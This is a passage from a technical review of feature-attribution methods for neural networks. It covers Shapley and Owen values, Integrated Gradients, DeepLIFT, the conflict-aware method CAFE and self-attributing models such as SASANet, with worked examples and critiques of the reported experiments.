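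#### Tests of the model's outputs

Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments on image classifiers, an object detector, a face-attribute model and an anomaly detector. They compared ShapBPT with several gradient-based methods, and with SHAP's rectangles and LIME at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. They used insertion and deletion curves to measure how well each method's ranking of pixels predicted changes in the output.

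With the convolutional network ResNet50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, the rectangles did slightly better on insertion and ShapBPT did better on deletion. With a transformer called SwinViT on 621 photographs, ShapBPT led on every measure. Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT had a consistent advantage over the rectangles across all the experiments, but their significance tests show only that the methods' mean scores were not all equal, which could be due to a single poor method.

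The second experiment gives the clearest evidence because the correct scores are known. Its artificial model returns the share of an object's pixels that are present. This model is linear, so every tree eventually leads to the same correct scores, and the methods differ only in how quickly they reach them. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget. In a follow-up with budgets of up to 2,000 runs, the rectangles needed many more runs for similar results.

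Zhou and colleagues list a perturbation test among their measures but report no result for it, so their published numbers give little reason to think that O-Shap describes a model's outputs better than competing methods do.

#### Agreement with human outlines

Both papers also compare the highest-scoring pixels with outlines that people drew around the object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. These are O-Shap's results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, alongside those of SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method.

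| Measure (higher is better) | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intersection over union | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of score energy on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with a bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |

O-Shap clearly leads on the first measure only. Comparing its segments with rectangles and standard colour-based patches would isolate the segments' effect, but the paper shows this comparison only as heatmaps, without scores.

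High overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness for either method. Object outlines tend to follow edges and changes of colour, and so do the regions that share a score. When Rashid and colleagues removed colour from their merging rule, the best overlap fell by 24%, even with the same model. A classifier may also use the background. Rashid and colleagues describe the other methods' maps for SwinViT as confused because they give much weight to the background, but a faithful map of a model that recognises boats by the water would do the same.

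The human study has a similar limit. Twenty graduate students each ranked four unlabelled explanations for four images by how much each helped them understand the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank | p-value against ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| GradCAM (gradient-based) | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 | 0.00008 |

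Only the difference from the rectangles is significant at the usual 5% level. The students said they preferred ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp and had little noise, but the students had no way to check which pixels the model had used.

Zhou and colleagues' claims about O-Shap's speed also need correcting. They say SHAP's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels and O-Shap's much more slowly, but in their measurements O-Shap's time grew faster. Going from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels raised it about tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, while SHAP's rose less than threefold, from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds. O-Shap still took less time at both sizes.

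### Does the dummy axiom fail for images?

Zhou and colleagues adopt the Owen value because they think the ordinary dummy axiom is wrong for images. A network may respond to a region as long as most of the region's pixels are present, so removing any one pixel changes nothing. They argue that the axiom then gives every pixel in the region a score of zero, even though the region matters. They replace it with a group version that requires features to score zero if their whole group never affects the output.

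The argument rests on a misreading of the axiom, which applies only to a feature that changes nothing when added to *any* set, including sets where the rest of its region is missing. If every pixel in a region met that condition, adding them one by one would never change the output, so the region would not matter either. Redundant pixels do not meet the condition. If a model returns 1 when at least one of two pixels is present, each pixel adds 1 when the other is absent, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

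The Owen value also satisfies the axiom that a feature that never changes v scores zero. This holds under any grouping because every term in the Owen formula is feature i's contribution to some set. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists this property among the five that uniquely determine the Owen value, and *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) derives it for its own Owen scores. Stopping the calculation early breaks the axiom, because a pixel the model ignores then gets an equal share of its unsplit region's score.

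Zhou and colleagues also state that only the Owen value satisfies completeness, linearity and their group versions of symmetry and dummy. Dividing each group's merged score equally among its members satisfies all four too. With the groups {1} and {2, 3}, equal division gives scores of 7, 2.5 and 2.5. The Owen value violates their symmetry axiom as printed, because the axiom compares two members of a group only when all other groups are absent. Without feature 1, features 2 and 3 both return 0, so the axiom requires them to have equal scores, but their Owen values are 3.5 and 1.5. Comparing the two features in every set would repair the symmetry axiom, but ruling out equal division would still require the ordinary dummy axiom, which the paper discards.

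### Events and their features

The groups are less arbitrary when the data come in natural units. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) presents two methods for explaining networks that predict future links from past events, such as which user edited which Wikipedia page and when. The first gives each event a Shapley value. The second uses Owen values to divide an event's score among its features, timestamp and the node it came from.

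The exact Owen values of an event's parts would sum to the event's Shapley value. The program estimates these Owen values by combining 550 random sets of other events with a sample of the event's own parts. The first method instead uses KernelSHAP on whole events, so the two estimates of an event's score can differ because of sampling error.

Sussek and Heindorf tested how much the network's output changed when they kept only the highest-scoring parts of the input. Over several datasets and measures, the Owen method had an average rank of 1.58 and the event method 2.19, ahead of two earlier explainers, TempME (2.92) and TGNN-Explainer (3.31). The Owen method may do better partly because it scores finer units, so it can keep one useful feature and discard the rest of an event. The margins on real data were often small. On Wikipedia, the average change in predicted probability was 0.045 for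 the Owen method and 0.048 for the event method when they deleted the remaining events, but the event method had the smaller change when they replaced those events with average ones. The Owen method's finer scores took about 50 seconds per event, while the event method took 1.8 seconds for a whole explanation.

A software bug provided a better test. Sussek and Heindorf built artificial data in which every gap between events was 1 and every feature was 0, then trained TGAT, a common network, to predict the absolute time. TGAT receives only time gaps, so it should not have been able to do this, but it was highly accurate. The event scores pointed to one event, and the Owen values assigned most of that event's score to a node whose features were all zero.

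This led them to the code. When a node had no earlier neighbours, the program used dummy events dated to time 0 instead. The network's attention normally ignores such events, but with no real events to attend to, it spread evenly over them, and the time elapsed since time 0 revealed the date.

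## Features that cancel inside the network

Fixing the groups settles how features share a joint effect, but it does not help when features work against each other. Take a neuron in a model that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2).

Here x1 is 1 if the patient has chest pain, x2 is 1 if the pain worsens with breathing, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a patient with both symptoms, the weighted sum is −0.1, so the neuron returns 0, as it does for a patient with neither.

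A small change in either symptom leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero, and so is any score that multiplies the gradient by the input. The Shapley value averages each symptom's effect over both orders of adding them. Chest pain adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.45. The other symptom removes 0.9 if it comes second and changes nothing if it comes first, so it scores −0.45.

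Both lists sum to 0, as completeness requires, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. But a doctor who sees two zeros will think the chest pain had no effect on the neuron, when in fact another symptom cancelled its effect. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this neuron to introduce CAFE, an attribution method that records such cancelled effects.

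### How gradient methods keep the sum

Plain gradients are not even complete. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero although x accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fix this with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

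IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

In the flat example, the average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so its score is 1. The scores are complete because the terms (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i sum to the output's rate of change at each point on the line, and adding up these rates from one end to the other gives the total change in the output.

If the three features of the running example can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for feature 1 is 2 + 4t + 6t² when all three equal t, which averages 6 as t goes from 0 to 1. The other two features get 4 and 2, so Integrated Gradients agrees with the Shapley value. The agreement depends on how the model behaves between off and on. Replacing 4·z1·z2 with 4·z1²·z2 doesn't change the output for any of the eight on/off combinations, but it changes the first two Integrated Gradients scores to 6⅔ and 3⅓.

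For the heart-attack neuron, the weighted sum is −0.1t, which is negative all along the line, so the neuron stays off and both scores are zero. Adding a small constant, 0.05, to the weighted sum turns the neuron on for the first half of the line, and the scores become 0.45 and −0.5. Integrated Gradients can therefore show a conflict, but only if the line passes through a region where the neuron is on.

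A feature's gradient can also change sign along the integration path, so positive and negative contributions cancel within its score. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares several path methods and finds that the two with the best fidelity and stability ignore the sign of each step's gradient and use the sign of the change in output instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their axioms single out the straight line among all paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offers four new sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey count the agreement between different sets of axioms in the method's favour, but note that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. These results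 don't solve the problem with the neuron, where the straight line gives both features an attribution of zero.

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the input with those on the baseline. Under its Rescale rule, if a neuron's weighted sum changes by Δu and its output by Δy, each input's score is its part of Δu times Δy/Δu. The parts sum to Δu, so the scores sum to Δy. Multiplying these ratios backwards through the layers gives input scores that sum to the change in the network's output. The heart-attack neuron has Δy = 0 and Δu = −0.1, so the ratio is 0 and chest pain again gets a score of 0.

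In a ReLU network with no bias terms and a baseline of zero, both methods give exactly the gradient times the input. Scaling the input of such a network scales every weighted sum by the same factor, so no neuron switches on or off along the line from the baseline to the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites theoretical and experimental results suggesting that the methods also behave similarly in deep ReLU networks in general.

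### Separating positive and negative inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues give DeepLIFT a second rule, RevealCancel, for this problem. Let P be the total of a neuron's positive inputs and Q the size of its negative ones, both measured as changes from the baseline sum u₀. With f as the activation function, the positive inputs share

Δy⁺ = ½ · [f(u₀ + P) − f(u₀)] + ½ · [f(u₀ + P − Q) − f(u₀ − Q)].

The first bracket is the positive inputs' effect without the negative inputs, and the second is their effect with the negative inputs present. The negative inputs share the corresponding average, Δy⁻. Within each sign, the rule divides the total in proportion to the inputs. For the heart-attack neuron, P = 0.9 and Q = 1, so the positive inputs get 0.45 and the negative inputs get −0.45.

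These are the Shapley values of a game in which all positive inputs form one player and all negative inputs form the other. RevealCancel therefore has its own grouping conflicts. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) with every feature at 1, it gives 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5, while the Shapley values of the three separate features are 5/6, 5/6 and −2/3.

Researchers disagree about how to divide the output of min(x1, x2) between its inputs. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Rescale give the whole output of 1 to x1. RevealCancel and the Shapley value give each feature ½. Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided result misleading because both features matter, while Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. The choice is less subjective once the baseline stands for absence. Removing either feature then takes the output to 0, so a score of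 zero for x2 is misleading about what the output depends on. That score would be right if the question were which feature to increase.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They erased up to a fifth of an image's pixels, chosen by score, to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel worked best, and Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input. Erasing a pixel returns it to the baseline, so the test suits a rule that approximates Shapley values for that baseline.

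Their DNA experiment is more relevant to cancellation. They inserted binding patterns for two proteins into random sequences of 200 letters and trained a network with one output for "both present". In sequences that contained both patterns, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes assigned a score of zero or less to a strong match for one of them. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this.

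On the convolutional layers, however, RevealCancel added noise. A neuron there may detect a short pattern, and when it stays off, its small positive inputs may only reflect a chance resemblance to that pattern. If so, Rescale's attribution of zero to those inputs is better. The best version used Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel after them. The arithmetic at a neuron is the same whether a cancelled input is suppressed evidence or noise.

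### When a conflict counts as hidden

Dejl and colleagues define conflict by removal. A set C *counteracts* a set D if

[v(N) − v(N without C)] / [v(N without C) − v(N without C and D)] < 0.

The denominator is the change from adding D while C is absent, and the numerator is the change from then restoring C. The magnitude is the smaller of these two changes in absolute value. Two sets are in conflict if either counteracts the other, and the conflict's magnitude is the larger of the magnitudes in the two directions. For the heart-attack neuron, the ratio is −0.9/0.9 when C is the breathing symptom and D is the chest pain, so the magnitude is 0.9. With C and D swapped, both changes are zero.

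The definition also applies to neurons inside a network. No feature in the running example lowers the output, so no two features conflict. But in the network that computes 2·z1 as 5·z1 − 3·z1, the two pathways conflict at the output with a magnitude of 3.

A method *hides* a conflict if it gives D a total score of zero or fails to give C and D opposite signs. It *underreports* the conflict if the signs are wrong or D's total is smaller than the largest magnitude among its conflicts. Only minimal conflicts count, meaning those that no smaller subsets would produce. By these definitions, Integrated Gradients hides the neuron's conflict, and the Shapley value underreports it because D's total of 0.45 is less than the conflict's magnitude of 0.9.

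That verdict on the Shapley value assumes that 0.9 is the right attribution for chest pain, which is debatable. Chest pain has an effect of 0.9 in a patient without the other symptom. In this patient, removing the chest pain changes nothing, and the Shapley value of 0.45 is the average of the two cases. A reader who wants to know what the neuron would have returned without the opposing symptom needs 0.9, but the definition doesn't show that every reader needs it.

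*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes an opposing axiom, "No-Cancellation Completeness", which requires the absolute scores to sum to the absolute change in output. Its rationale is that large scores that cancel can satisfy ordinary completeness while misrepresenting each feature. For the heart-attack neuron, only two scores of zero would satisfy the axiom. The concern is reasonable for methods that produce large opposite scores by accident, but the axiom is too strict. In the linear model x1 − x2 with both features at 1, it forbids the scores 1 and −1, which are the values of the model's two terms.

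### How CAFE computes its scores

CAFE, short for Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations, gives each feature a positive and a negative score. A forward pass computes both totals for every neuron:

- **Input.** A feature's difference from the baseline counts as positive or negative according to its sign.
- **Linear layers.** A positive weight leaves the two scores in place, and a negative weight swaps them. Bias terms enter as extra inputs with scores of their own. The heart-attack neuron gets a positive total P of 0.9 and a negative total Q of 1.
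- **Activation functions.** CAFE mixes two estimates of how much of P and Q gets through. The *linear flow* multiplies both by the slope between the neuron's baseline and actual outputs, as Rescale does. The *peak flow* also includes effects that the opposing inputs cancelled. It adds the cancelled amount to the positive and the negative side alike, so their difference stays correct.

The mixture is (1 − c) · linear flow + c · peak flow, where the user sets the *conflict sensitivity constant* c between 0 and 1. A backward pass then divides the final totals among the features and biases that contributed to them.

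The formulas are long because they must work for any activation function, but for a ReLU neuron with a baseline activation of zero they reduce to two cases.

| State of the neuron | Linear flow (positive, negative) | Peak flow | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (P > Q) | P, Q | P, Q | P, Q |
| Off (P ≤ Q) | 0, 0 | P, P | cP, cP |

The constant c therefore matters only at neurons that are off. The heart-attack neuron is off, and its combined scores (positive minus negative) depend on c as follows.

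| Method | Chest pain | Worse with breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Rescale, CAFE with c = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, RevealCancel, CAFE with c = 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| CAFE with c = 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The agreement in the middle row occurs only when the neuron is off. For ReLU(2·x1 − x2) with both features at 1, the neuron is on. CAFE then gives 2 and −1 for every c, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

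With other activation functions, CAFE also uses the peak flow to limit the linear flow, so the linear flow never exceeds what the activation function can produce. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero before flattening out. Dejl and colleagues describe a GELU neuron where gradient times input scores a feature at 8.69, although that feature could raise the output by at most 0.16.

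In a network trained on intensive-care records, one neuron raises the predicted risk of death when blood oxygen is low, unless the patient is old or came in for a planned admission. For a patient with all three features, the neuron stayed off, and almost every gradient-based method gave low oxygen a score of zero. CAFE with c = 1 gave it 0.42. It gave age a positive score of 0.54, because age also raised the risk through another neuron, and a negative score of 0.27 for its part in cancelling the oxygen signal. Combining these into a single score of 0.27 would hide both roles. Dejl and colleagues have not yet tested whether the separate scores help users, and they call for such studies.

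### What the theorems guarantee

Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE is complete for every value of c. At each layer, the positive total minus the negative total equals the change from the baseline activation, and the cancelled amounts drop out of the difference. Completeness therefore can't be used to choose c.

The total includes the bias scores, and the theorem's baseline output comes from a copy of the network with all biases removed, so the feature scores alone need not sum to v(N) − v(∅). For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 1. CAFE gives the feature a score of 2 and the bias a score of −1, so the feature score alone is twice the actual change.

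A second theorem shows that CAFE is *locally conflict-aware*, meaning that it neither hides nor underreports a minimal conflict at any single neuron. The theorem holds for multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) with ReLU units, when c = 1 and the baseline is zero. It does not extend to conflicts across several layers. For example, the function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) returns 0 for every x, but at x = 1 CAFE with c = 1 assigns 1 to the feature and −1 to the biases. This happens because each neuron passes on a cancelled effect, even though no effect could ever reach the output.

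CAFE can also miss effects when the activation function is not monotonic. A GELU neuron with inputs of −2 and −5 outputs almost exactly 0, the same as at the baseline, so CAFE gives both inputs a score of zero. Without the −5, the −2 would have lowered the output by about 0.05.

Another guarantee, *missingness*, gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, which hides some opposing influences. If the patient has chest pain but no change with breathing, the neuron returns 0.9 partly because the second symptom is absent, yet that symptom scores zero. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept and finds that explaining the predicted class on images of that class misses most of the evidence from absent concepts. It proposes computing the same class's attributions on other images, where the inhibiting concept is present and can get a negative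 score, but warns that negative scores can also be noise.

Neither DeepLIFT nor CAFE satisfies implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect of DeepLIFT because training can produce different weights that compute the same function. For a network that computes 5·z1 − 3·z1, CAFE gives feature 1 a positive score of 5 and a negative score of 3, but for one that computes 2·z1 directly, it gives 2 and 0. A method meant to reveal opposing pathways has to score these two networks differently. The Shapley value can detect the conflict in the heart-attack neuron from the outputs alone, so that example doesn't require giving up implementation invariance.

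### Tests with known conflicts

To compare methods, Dejl and colleagues generated data in which each continuous feature x_i has an on/off partner that cancels it when on. The target is the sum of w_i·x_i over the features whose partner is off. They took w_i·x_i as the correct score for every continuous feature, cancelled or not, and −w_i·x_i as the correct score for a partner that is on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for two pairs, both in networks built by hand to compute the target exactly and in trained networks.

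| Method | Built by hand | Trained, ReLU | Trained, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.31 | 3.18 | 3.07 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

CAFE with c = 1 also had the lowest error in all the larger versions, but the scores counted as "correct" were defined in a way that presupposes its answer. When a partner cancels a feature, the exact Shapley values are half of w_i·x_i and half of −w_i·x_i. They must therefore differ from the "correct" scores by half the cancelled effect, and their measured error is indeed about half that of Integrated Gradients. The results on trained networks are more informative, because CAFE still recovers most of the cancelled effects there even though nobody arranged the neurons to suit it.

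Dejl and colleagues left RevealCancel, the closest competitor, out of their comparison, saying the only available implementation was for an old version of TensorFlow. However, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the rule in its account of a different software package, so a comparison may have been possible.

### Infidelity on real data

Dejl and colleagues then measured infidelity on seven tabular datasets, using multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and FT-Transformers, a transformer design for tabular data. They added random noise to the continuous features and randomly redrew some categories. These are selected results for the smaller of two noise levels. Lower infidelity is better.

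| Network and data | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley values | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, home-equity loans | 13.81 | 12.39 | 14.52 | 11.89 | 12.13 |
| MLP, reoffending (COMPAS) | 12.01 | 11.92 | 12.85 | 11.94 | 12.06 |
| MLP, income | 27.578 | 27.598 | 27.554 | 27.549 | 27.552 |
| MLP, forest cover | 618.0 | 577.8 | 616.8 | 605.5 | 617.0 |
| Transformer, home-equity loans | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
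| Transformer, German credit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, Titanic survival | 4.17 | 4.32 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.93 |
| Transformer, intensive care | 6.40 | 6.16 | 5.78 | 6.06 | 6.25 |

With c = 0.5, CAFE matched or beat every comparably fast method on the MLPs and beat them on five of the seven datasets for the transformers. Many margins are tiny. On the income data, for example, CAFE and Integrated Gradients differ by about 0.1% on the MLP. The clearest gain is on home-equity loans, where raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowered infidelity on the MLP by 18%.

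The transformer results are weaker evidence that conflicts matter. Most of CAFE's advantage over Integrated Gradients already appears at c = 0, which ignores cancelled effects, and raising c worsened the results on the credit and intensive-care data. Most of the gain must therefore come from other parts of the method. One possible source is that CAFE treats the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on the others, as constants. Its scores therefore also leave out any influence a feature has on those weights.

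Dejl and colleagues expected c = 0.5 to beat c = 1 on real data because real conflicts are more complex and the scores for them noisier. A simpler reason may be that full credit for a cancelled effect is right only when the opposing feature is removed. In the heart-attack neuron, the combined scores are 0.9c for the chest pain and −0.9c for the other symptom. Removing the chest pain changes nothing, so the squared error is (0.9c)². Removing the other symptom raises the output by 0.9, so the squared error is (0.9 − 0.9c)². The average of the two errors is 0.405 at c = 0 and at c = 1, but only 0.2025 at c = 0.5.

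These experiments cannot settle whether 0.45 or 0.9 is the better size for a score, because Dejl and colleagues used a version of infidelity that does not change when all of an input's scores are multiplied by the same factor. In this test, c affects only the weight of neurons that are off relative to those that are on.

One advantage of CAFE with c = 1 is that its scores are more stable. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2) with x1 = 1, and x2 moves from −1.01 to −0.99. The output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient-times-input scores jump from 0 and 0 to 1 and −0.99. CAFE's scores with c = 1 change only from 1 and −1 to 1 and −0.99. On the home-equity MLP, the largest relative change in scores under small perturbations was 0.059 for c = 1, 0.102 for c = 0.5 and 0.112 for Integrated Gradients.

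CAFE is also fast, since it needs one forward and one backward pass. On the same network, a run with c = 0.5 took 0.06 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for sampled Shapley values and 50 seconds for KernelSHAP.

### How common cancellation is

Dejl and colleagues report that 49% of neurons in the MLPs and 30% in the transformers are "engaged in a conflict". They counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs. This includes some neurons without a conflict. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(−x1 − x2) is inactive when both features are 1, but both features lower the sum. The count also leaves out active neurons with opposing inputs. For ReLU units, the figures are better read as an upper limit on how many neurons could have a conflict that the local gradient misses.

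Liu and colleagues measure cancellation in their digit-reading networks by adding up the absolute values of the positive and negative contributions and dividing by the absolute value of the net contribution. This ratio was roughly three times as large for whole pathways as for single connections, and its distribution was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starts. Splitting a contribution into finer parts can only raise the gross total, so some increase is inevitable, but it need not be threefold.

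### Conflict scores when the data change

CAFE also gives each input a conflict score, the smaller of its total positive and total negative feature scores. Dejl and colleagues explored whether this score can help diagnose *distribution shift*, where a model is used on data unlike its training data.

In the first experiment, two features always agreed during training, and either one was enough to predict the label. As predicted, conflict scores after training rose when the second feature took a random wrong value and fell when it was missing.

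The second experiment used images with one digit above another, both related to the label during training. Replacing the lower digit with a picture of clothing or with a random digit reduced the network's largest class score by similar amounts, although Dejl and colleagues had expected a smaller drop for the random digit. The conflict score separated the two cases, tending to rise more with the random digit. A detector that uses only the largest class score would register a change in the input, but could not distinguish whether familiar evidence was absent or contradictory.

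Dejl and colleagues describe this work as largely exploratory, and all the shifts were artificial. The conflict score also grows with the overall size of the feature scores, so a drop may reflect less evidence of every kind rather than less disagreement. Dividing by the net contribution, as Liu and colleagues do, would help separate the two.

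## Models built so that their output is a sum of feature contributions

The methods described so far compute scores for a trained model without changing it. An alternative is to train a model whose output is the sum of one contribution per feature, so each prediction's contributions serve as its scores.

### Additive models

Statisticians have built such models since the 1980s, when Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the *generalized additive model* (GAM):

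f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each function uses a single feature, so a user can plot it and read off the feature's contribution at any value. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replaced the classical curves with small neural networks, one per feature. In a classifier, the sum is usually the log-odds of a class, so the contributions do not add up to its probability.

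With a fixed baseline, feature i's score is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Removing the feature changes the output by this amount, whichever other features are present. Shapley, Banzhaf, Owen and occlusion therefore all give the feature this score, and merging features never changes their total score.

A GAM cannot represent the running example. In a GAM, switching on feature 2 has the same effect with or without feature 1, but in the example it adds at least 4 in one case and nothing in the other. The GAM with the smallest squared error over the eight inputs has contributions of 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −2.5. These contributions are the Banzhaf values again, with the same R² of 0.70, but the error is now in the prediction instead of the explanation. For the full input, the contributions and constant sum exactly to the GAM's output of 8, but the right answer is 12.

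A GAM with added functions of two features is called a GA²M. The best one for the example is wrong by only 0.75 on each of the eight inputs, but it doesn't give each feature a single score unless someone divides each pair's term between its two features. Users can view each pair's function as a contour plot, but Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the plots from popular versions are too irregular to check against domain knowledge. Koike's alternative allows each pair only a simple bump-shaped function. On six tabular datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms.

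The loss of accuracy is often small on tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that GAMs remained competitive with neural networks, particularly on smaller datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 20 datasets with a similar result. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that GAMs do worse where interactions among many features dominate, and a user may not know in advance whether such interactions dominate.

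### Exact sums without exact effects

*Self-attributing networks* avoid this limit by letting each contribution depend on the whole input:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x).

The running example now fits exactly. One solution is φ₁ = 2·z1, φ₂ = 4·z1·z2 and φ₃ = 6·z1·z2·z3. For the full input, the contributions are 2, 4 and 6, and the network adds them to get its output of 12. But removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12, not 2, because the other two contributions also use z1. Removing feature 2 lowers it by 10, not 4.

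A network that assigned the whole output to φ₃ and zero to the other two would make the same predictions. Requiring the scores to sum exactly to the output therefore constrains them no more than completeness does, so designers have to add other requirements.

Self-explaining neural networks (SENN) are an early example. In the version where each feature has its own coefficient, the output is f(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)·xᵢ + b, and a training penalty pushes each aᵢ(x) towards the gradient for feature i. The coefficients can equal the gradients exactly only if doubling every feature doubles f − b, which makes a smooth model linear. In the running example, the gradients at the full input are 12, 10 and 6, which sum to 28. A SENN therefore has to trade accuracy for coefficients that describe its local behaviour.

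### SASANet

Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023), in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, require the contributions to be the Shapley values of the network's own output. Their network, SASANet, accepts any subset of the features, so v(S) is simply its output for that subset and nobody has to choose replacement values. Training has three parts:

1. **A sequence of marginal contributions.** One module takes the features in a random order and outputs a number Δ for each, its effect given the features before it. Adding the first k of these numbers to φ₀ gives a prediction from k features.
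2. **Labels for partial inputs.** Training compares every such partial sum with the true label. The prediction for a subset should then approach the average label among data that match the input on those features.
3. **Internal distillation.** A second module looks at all the available features at once and learns to output φᵢ, with (φᵢ − Δ)² as its loss over random orders. The best answer to a squared loss is the mean, so φᵢ approaches feature i's average marginal contribution. The sum of these averages is the final prediction.

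The averages are Shapley values only if the first module's total for a set does not depend on the order of the features. Suppose two features each add nothing when they come first, but feature 2 adds 1 after feature 1, and feature 1 adds 3 after feature 2. The averages are 1.5 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, so the final output is 2. The Shapley values of that output are 1 and 1, because neither feature adds anything alone.

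The second part of the training is meant to prevent this, because every order of the same set has the same average label as its target. It also rules out a network that returns 0 whenever any feature is missing. Such a network could predict well on complete inputs, and its exact Shapley values would be equal for all features.

The convergence proof assumes a sufficiently flexible network, gradients that do not vanish and enough sampled orders. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training cannot cover every order. When features are continuous, few training examples match an input exactly on any subset of them, so the network has to estimate most of the averages by generalising from other examples.

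These are results from their accuracy tests. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Model | Income (average precision) | Higgs boson (average precision) | Card fraud (average precision) | Insurance (root-mean-square error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.697 | 0.859 | 0.793 | 0.232 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.231 |
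| Neural additive model | 0.657 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.238 |
| SENN | 0.607 | 0.756 | 0.771 | 0.267 |
| SASANet | 0.686 | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.238 |

SASANet scores between the two unconstrained models on all three classification tasks and does slightly worse than both on the insurance data. The additive model performs about as well as the ordinary network except on the Higgs data, where it does worse by about 0.1 because it lacks interactions.

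Sun and colleagues also estimated the true Shapley values of 1,000 predictions per dataset, using 10,000 random feature orders for each prediction. SASANet's root-mean-square error never exceeded 0.113, even on artificially shifted data, while KernelSHAP's was always at least 0.348. This is good evidence that the distillation works, but weaker evidence against KernelSHAP, which replaces missing features with other values and therefore estimates the Shapley values of a different value function v.

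SASANet's value function v is close to the conditional value function, so a feature can get a score for what it reveals about another feature. This is a problem for audits. The scores are still Shapley values, so grouping conflicts also remain.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler design called ViaSHAP, a single network that outputs a contribution for each feature and uses their sum as its prediction. Its loss is the prediction error plus β times the Shapley regression error, with the network's own predictions on masked inputs serving as v. SASANet had already used Shapley values to form predictions in 2023, although Alkhatib and colleagues believe they were the first to do so.

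If the network is flexible enough, the split of each prediction that minimizes this loss is the exact Shapley split. But the loss also pushes the network toward weaker interactions between features. The regression error is zero only if the output on every masked input equals the sum of the remaining features' contributions, and a network with that property is a GAM.

In practice, building the model this way seems to reduce predictive performance only slightly. On 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP ranked highest on average and did not differ significantly from two leading tree-based methods. Raising β made the scores more accurate and did not hurt predictions until β reached about 200 times its default. But the versions built from ordinary fully connected networks did worse than all the competitors.

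### Sum-of-Parts

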